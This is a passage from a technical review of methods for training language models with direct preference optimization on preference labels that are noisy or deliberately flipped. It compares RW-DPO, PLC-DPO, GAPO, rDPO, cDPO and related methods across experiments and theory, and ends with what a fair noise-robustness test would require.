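| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO score about the same, and neither scores worse as more labels are flipped. Yet Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO put the same average weight on the reversed label for flipped and unflipped pairs. This appears to contradict the AUROC of 0.731 that Cho and colleagues report. The results may differ because the weights were measured at different times. Cho and colleagues trained for one pass and recorded each pair's weight before the model had trained on that pair. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the final model after two passes, when it may have memorised many flipped labels. Their figures for RW-DPO come from the second pass, which gives RW-DPO an advantage in this comparison.

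The win rates are poor evidence that RW-DPO or PLC-DPO succeeds by finding flipped labels. Both methods also beat DPO without deliberately flipped labels, with win rates of 52.8% for RW-DPO and 53.8% for PLC-DPO. Errors in the original labels could explain this, but so could a change in how far training moves the model.

### When random flips leave the direction unbiased

In a linear model, only the direction of the estimated preference weights affects how answers rank, not their length. Luo and colleagues note that random flips shorten DPO's estimate without turning it, under these conditions:

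- the reward gap is a linear function of fixed features
- every label is flipped with the same probability, below one half, whatever the features are
- the distribution of the features looks the same from every direction, as with independent normal variables of equal variance
- the amount of data is unlimited.

The recorded label then depends on the features only through the true reward gap. Since the features have no asymmetry that could favour another direction, the best-fitting vector points in the right direction. The researchers expect this result to hold for large finite samples but do not prove it. The result explains why DPO and rDPO had the same average angle error in their simulations, since a correction could improve only the vector's length.

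The protection disappears when flips depend on an irrelevant feature and the features have a skewed distribution. DPO's average angle error was then 0.591 radians, compared with 0.153 with error-free labels. RW-DPO reduced it only to 0.566, and at a flip rate of 0.4 every method was off by about 1 radian (nearly 60 degrees). Language models are not linear and there is no reason to expect their features to be symmetric, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for them either.

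### Translated prompts and disturbed parameters

Two other methods use evidence beyond the margin to judge whether a label is reliable. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* uses consistency under translation. It translates prompts from English to Chinese and back, which should leave the better answer unchanged. A small network weights each training pair based on the sum and difference of its two implicit rewards. After a trial update with those weights, the method checks whether the model's confident choices on the original prompts stay the same on the translated ones, then adjusts the network to make those choices more consistent.

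On forum-post summaries with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, the method beat DPO in 61.6%, 61.1% and 61.1% of comparisons, more than any baseline. On HH-RLHF it won 65.1%, 74.0% and 40.6%, with ties not counted as wins. The network separated flipped labels from the rest best on summaries with 20% flipped, where the mean weights were 0.33 for flipped labels and 0.72 for the others. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the means were 0.50 and 0.52, so it barely separated them. A version that used clean labels instead of translated prompts did about as well in most settings but worse at 20% flips, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of collecting a small but representative clean set.

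*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes geometric anchoring, or GAPO. For each batch, the method shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, and measures how far each pair's margin falls. It treats a large fall as a sign of fragility and gives that pair less weight. On Mistral-7B with 20% random flips, GAPO scored 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.4 for Dr. DPO and 25.1 for SimPO, the loss GAPO builds on. Without added flips, GAPO scored 35.7 and SimPO 32.1, so GAPO's lead over SimPO was no larger with noise.

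It is also unclear why the signal should detect flipped labels. Reversing a label reverses the sign of the margin's change under a given shift. If a flipped pair goes against the general trend, its margin should rise when the average margin falls, and the pair should therefore receive more weight. The researchers nevertheless report that corrupted labels are more common than average among the pairs with the lowest weights.

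### Models that judge their own labels

In all of these methods, the model whose errors they are meant to prevent also helps decide which labels are wrong. This is a weakness because, if the model has learned a mistake, correct labels that contradict it look flipped, and reducing their influence makes the mistake harder to correct.

Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case for the linear model, in which annotators err on exactly the pairs that a wrong direction ranks differently from the true one. When preferences are strong, the recorded labels agree almost perfectly with the wrong direction, even though most of them are correct. DPO moves towards that direction, and RW-DPO, which starts from DPO's solution, stays near it because no label looks wrong. A milder version could arise if annotators often choose the longer answer regardless of quality. A model that learns this habit will treat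 correct labels that favour short answers as likely errors.

In control experiments on PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random. Extending the warm-up with plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC, from 0.731 to 0.734, and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. In the standard run, the first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction, so early misjudgements had little direct influence. On the 8,000 unmodified pairs mentioned earlier, the flip weights also predicted where an independent reward model disagreed with the labels, with an AUROC of 0.779.

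These controls make it unlikely that PLC-DPO merely amplifies chance effects of early training. They are less informative about systematic errors, because random flips have no pattern a model could learn and a reward model may share its biases with the labels or the trained model. Most of the win rates also rely on the same reward model's judgements. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors.

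In Cho and colleagues' own test with flips on hard pairs, the AUROC was 0.293 when 5% of labels were corrupted, 0.368 at 10%, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. Values below 0.5 are worse than guessing. At 5% corruption, the mean flip weight was 0.074 on the corrupted pairs and 0.275 on the others, so the method trusted the corrupted labels more than the others on average. They call this a soft diagnostic because the other pairs may contain natural errors, but such errors would have to be very common to explain the result at 5%.

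The check with translated prompts has a similar gap, because a model that consistently prefers longer answers will make the same choice after translation, and the check will miss its bias. FA-DPO's warm-up shows how much the method depends on the language model's early state, but the paper does not test a case in which that state is systematically wrong.

Pair-by-pair estimates also work against rare but correct preferences. In the language-model experiment with 20% flips, RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 15 of every 100 labels, 9 of which were unflipped. Those 9 contradicted the model's general pattern and probably included close calls, unusual requests and minority tastes. PLC-DPO's tie option could reduce the effect on such pairs, but on MultiPref the option's mean weight was 0.081 where annotators were unanimous and only 0.090 where they disagreed.

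None of these experiments measured how many correct labels of a rare kind each method discounted. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how many labels keep their full weight, how many lose part of it and how many are reversed, and, when the flips are known, the share of reliable labels wrongly reversed. With real labels, a practitioner could have experts relabel a random sample of the discounted pairs, sampling unusual kinds of prompt separately so that common ones do not dominate the results.

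## What tests with deliberately flipped labels show

Most of the evidence for noise-robust preference training comes from experiments with deliberately flipped labels. Researchers take a preference dataset, flip a chosen share of its labels at random, train models on the result with several methods, and use a judge model to compare the trained models' answers. They repeat this with different shares, usually up to 40%, and look for the method whose win rate falls least.

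Researchers know which labels they reversed, so they can check whether a method finds them. With 20% of labels reversed, a random selection of pairs would contain about 20% flips. For GAPO, Cho and colleagues found 30.1% flips among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% among the fifth with the highest. The comparable figures from earlier sections are 40% for the labels that RW-DPO marks and 60% for the pairs that ROPO drops. These figures rank the methods only loosely because the models and datasets differ. All three methods find flipped labels at a higher rate than random selection would, but none separates them cleanly from the rest.

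Tests with random flips share a weakness with the controls on PLC-DPO. Random flips have no pattern a model could learn, while the habits of real annotators do. Good results on these tests are therefore evidence about wrong clicks and lapses of attention, but provide little evidence about shared bias.

### Added flips on top of natural errors

The labels usually contain errors before anyone reverses them. If the natural noise rate is n and researchers reverse a random share a of the labels, the two rounds of flips combine as they do in cDPO:

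true rate = n + a − 2na = n + (1 − 2n)a

| Natural rate | True rate with 20% reversed | True rate with 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, every ten percentage points of added random flips raise the true noise rate by only six points, because some flips correct wrong labels. In that case, a results column headed "0%" is for labels with 20% noise.

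This matters for any baseline that is given the added rate as its assumed rate. Natural flips at rate n and added flips at rate a together multiply a preference's distance from 0.5 by (1 − 2n)(1 − 2a), and rDPO with an assumed rate of a removes only the second factor. For the earlier pair with p = 0.9, a natural rate of 0.2 and 20% added flips, the observed preference is 0.644. From this, rDPO with a rate of 0.2 learns 0.74, the same value plain DPO would learn from the original labels. With the true combined rate of 0.32, it would learn 0.9. So rDPO with the added rate can at best match plain DPO on the original dataset, and if another method beats it, part of the difference may come from giving rDPO the wrong rate.

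Nishimori and colleagues set the noise rate in both rDPO and cDPO to the rate of added flips. With no added flips, rDPO is therefore the same as DPO, and DPO, rDPO and cDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other on each dataset. The printed formula for cDPO swaps the two weights, so at a rate of zero it would train against every label. But cDPO's win rate on HH-RLHF with the original labels was 84.3%, against 84.5% for DPO, which shows that their code does not use the formula as printed.

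### How fast plain DPO degrades

Gao and colleagues reported that ten more percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but this holds only at very high noise rates. The claim is often repeated, and Liang and colleagues cite it as a reason for developing robust methods, without saying when it applies.

The researchers trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, on forum-post summaries and helpful dialogue. For each prompt, they generated eight answers with the starting model and grouped them into four pairs. They used a larger "gold" reward model to produce the correct labels, then flipped between 5% and 50% of them. They also used the gold model to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. They ran each setting with 5 to 10 random seeds.

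Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still beat the starting model at 45% noise but lost to it at 50%. This steep fall is unsurprising, because flipping 40% of the labels shrinks each preference's distance from an even split to a fifth of its original size, and flipping 50% removes it entirely.

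Other experiments show a gentler decline. The table gives the average fall in plain DPO's win rate for every ten points of added flips.

| Experiment | Range of added flips | Fall per ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | below 30% | under 10 |
| Gao and colleagues | above 40% | 20 to 30 |
| Liang and colleagues, six comparisons | 0 to 20% | 3.0 |
| Liang and colleagues, six comparisons | 20 to 40% | 2.0 |
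| Nishimori and colleagues, two datasets | 0 to 40% | 1.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | 10 to 30% | 5.7 |

Several differences could explain the gap. The other experiments flip at most 40% of labels, and natural errors in their labels dilute the effect of the added ones. In the T5 experiment the same model labels the data and judges the results, so there are no natural errors and every flip creates an error. The win rates are also measured against different opponents, so their scales differ. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Nishimori and colleagues report a win rate for the model before preference training, so it is hard to tell how much, if any, of a score at 40% flips comes from the preference labels.

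Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: random flips, the Bradley-Terry annotator described earlier, and normally distributed errors added to the gold rewards to imitate an imperfect reward model. The last two put most mistakes on pairs of answers with similar gold rewards. At equal noise rates, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. None of the three consistently favours one kind of answer, such as longer ones, so the conclusion doesn't cover errors that do.

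Simple remedies mostly failed in these tests. A larger beta did not help and sometimes hurt, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) clearly hurt. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in gold reward worked against the two kinds of noise that affect close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did nothing against random flips, because it selects pairs by the size of the gap, regardless of which answer the label favours. The filter as tested is not usable in practice, because it requires the gold model, and anyone who had that model could correct the labels directly.

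### Why some datasets tolerate more noise

Im and Li give a theoretical reason why the same share of flips can do very different amounts of damage. They study how often a model misranks new pairs after a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their assumptions are:

- each prompt has two possible answers, each a single token
- the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer
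- every label is flipped independently with the same probability.

Let d be the dimension of the representations, N the number of training examples, and k a measure of how tightly each cluster is packed. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the share of misranked pairs is at most a constant times

exp(−dk² / (5(2 + k)))

The noise rate does not appear in this bound, but the bound holds only for noise rates up to one half minus a term of order ((2 + k) / k) × √(log N / N). Tight clusters and plenty of data therefore keep errors rare until the noise rate is close to one half. With d = 512, the exponential factor is about 0.00004 at k = 0.5, but 0.47 at k = 0.125, where the bound guarantees very little. For loosely packed clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (k²(1 − 2 epsilon)²), which contains the same noise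 factor as the error bound for rDPO.

Im and Li expect the theorem to hold for the average noise rate when some labels are more likely to be flipped than others. That may fail if annotators err mainly on one side of a cluster, because the errors can tilt the boundary between the clusters even when the average rate is low.

They avoided HH-RLHF because its labels are already noisy, and instead used Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which consist of statements about a model's behaviour and have cleaner labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses at noise rates from 0 to 0.5, and averaged ten runs. The distance between the two clusters' centres was 5.1 for statements about removing safety precautions and 18.3 for statements about making "acausal trades" (bargains between parties who cannot communicate). It took more noise to reduce accuracy on the second set. A smaller Llama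 had less separated clusters on both sets and was the least robust, while an instruction-tuned version had the most separated clusters and was the most robust.

They advise measuring this separation before training and choosing a robust method such as Dr. DPO when the separation is low. The check takes little work, but they did not test whether Dr. DPO or any other robust loss helps in that case. They also measured only accuracy. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, ranking three methods by accuracy gave the reverse of their order by answer quality.

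### How the studies treated their rivals

The baselines rDPO and cDPO appear in many comparisons, but researchers set them up differently.

| Study and method | Rate given to rDPO and cDPO | Flips added | Models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, SymPO | the added rate | random, 20% to 40% | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini, against reference answers |
| Liang and colleagues, ROPO | the best of several, searched for each dataset and noise level | random, 20% and 40% | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B | GPT-4, against fixed answers |
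| Cho and colleagues, GAPO | neither is in the Mistral comparison | random, 20%; also by length on Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B, Pythia-2.8B | AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral, accuracy for Pythia |
| Cho and colleagues, PLC-DPO | unclear, since "rDPO" may be another method | random, and on hard pairs | five models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | mostly a reward model, against DPO |
| Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO | the added rate | 10% to 30% | a model with 1.5 billion parameters | against DPO trained on the original labels |

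The same or similar names can refer to different methods in these papers. The "R-DPO" in GAPO's main results is a correction for answer length, unrelated to the unbiased loss, and the "rDPO" in the PLC-DPO paper may be the same method. Nishimori and colleagues state that they ran only ROPO's loss, without the filter or the replacement pairs. That loss scored slightly above their sigmoid loss on the original HH-RLHF labels (86.3% against 85.8%) and below it on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped (58.4% against 60.7%). These results don't show how SymPO compares with the full ROPO method.

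Few of these studies repeat their training runs. The ten seeds in the SymPO experiments affect only how answers are generated, and Liang and colleagues report no seeds. In the GAPO paper, Cho and colleagues trained three more times on the original labels. GAPO averaged 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2 with a spread of 0.7, and SimPO averaged 31.4 with a spread of 1.4. If those spreads are standard deviations, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from chance. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO's lead of 0.4 points over Dr. DPO would then be too small to mean anything, and its lead of 2.7 over SimPO would be suggestive at best.

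### Where the baselines change places

The next table shows the difference in win rate, in percentage points, between plain DPO and each of rDPO and cDPO in the same study. A positive number means the method beat plain DPO. Only the signs are comparable across rows, because the opponents and judges differ.

| Study | Model and dataset | Flips added | rDPO minus DPO | cDPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
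| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | +0.6 | −23.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 40% | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 10% to 30%, averaged | +4.6 | −3.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, Dr. DPO | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | 40% | +4.5 | −3.3 |
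| *When Human Preferences Flip*, FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40%, chosen by features | −6.6 | +2.7 |

In the first five rows, rDPO matches or beats DPO and cDPO mostly does worse than DPO, as the theory predicts for random flips. In the last row, where the flips follow a pattern that no single rate can describe, rDPO does worse than DPO and cDPO does better. The results in that row are also erratic, since plain DPO's win rate rose by 8 points when the share of flipped labels went from 20% to 40%.

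Dr. DPO's ranking also depends on the type of flip. In its developers' test with random flips, it had the highest accuracy of all methods on Pythia-2.8B and HH-RLHF. On the same model and dataset, Cho and colleagues reversed labels based on answer length to imitate annotators who favour short answers. When they reversed 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO, while GAPO declined gradually. This fits the weakness, described earlier, of letting a model judge its own labels.

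Whether RE-PO beats DPO depends on the model. In the PLC-DPO experiments without added flips, Cho and colleagues compared each method with DPO on seven benchmarks. RE-PO beat DPO on six of them with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but lost on six with the 7-billion-parameter version. RE-PO's developers had found gains over DPO on both models they tried. In the same experiments by Cho and colleagues, cDPO lost to DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons, which agrees with the earlier evidence that smoothing hurts performance when no flips are added.

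### What a fair test would need

A test of methods for an unknown noise rate should hide the rate from the people who train the models. One group could draw a rate at random, flip that share of the labels, and pass on only the resulting dataset. The people training the models would then choose every setting from the noisy labels alone, with the same number of trial runs for each method. Plain DPO should use its runs to tune beta and the learning rate, since several robust losses also change how far training moves the model. One of the possible rates should be zero, because an unnecessary correction can do as much harm as a missing one.

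Existing studies meet these conditions more often for their own methods than for rival methods. Liang et al. and Luo et al. come close, since they kept their own methods' settings fixed across flip rates, but they gave rDPO and cDPO a new noise rate for each flip rate. SymPO's losses have no rate to set, so Nishimori et al. could test them without knowing the flip rate. All three studies include a condition with no added flips.

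Training each method several times would help detect small differences. If runs vary by the larger of the two spreads from the GAPO paper, three runs per method are enough to detect a gap of about 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but many published leads are smaller than that.

The hardest requirement to meet is a set of natural errors that people have checked. Cho and colleagues come closest by checking PLC-DPO against a reward model and the annotators of MultiPref, but neither check separates mistakes from differences of taste. MultiPref could support a better test because it has several annotators for each pair. Researchers could train on one randomly chosen label per pair, then ask experts to review a random sample of pairs, including those where every other annotator disagrees with the chosen label, and decide which labels are mistakes and which are defensible choices. They could then raise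 a method's score for discounting mistakes and lower it for discounting defensible choices.
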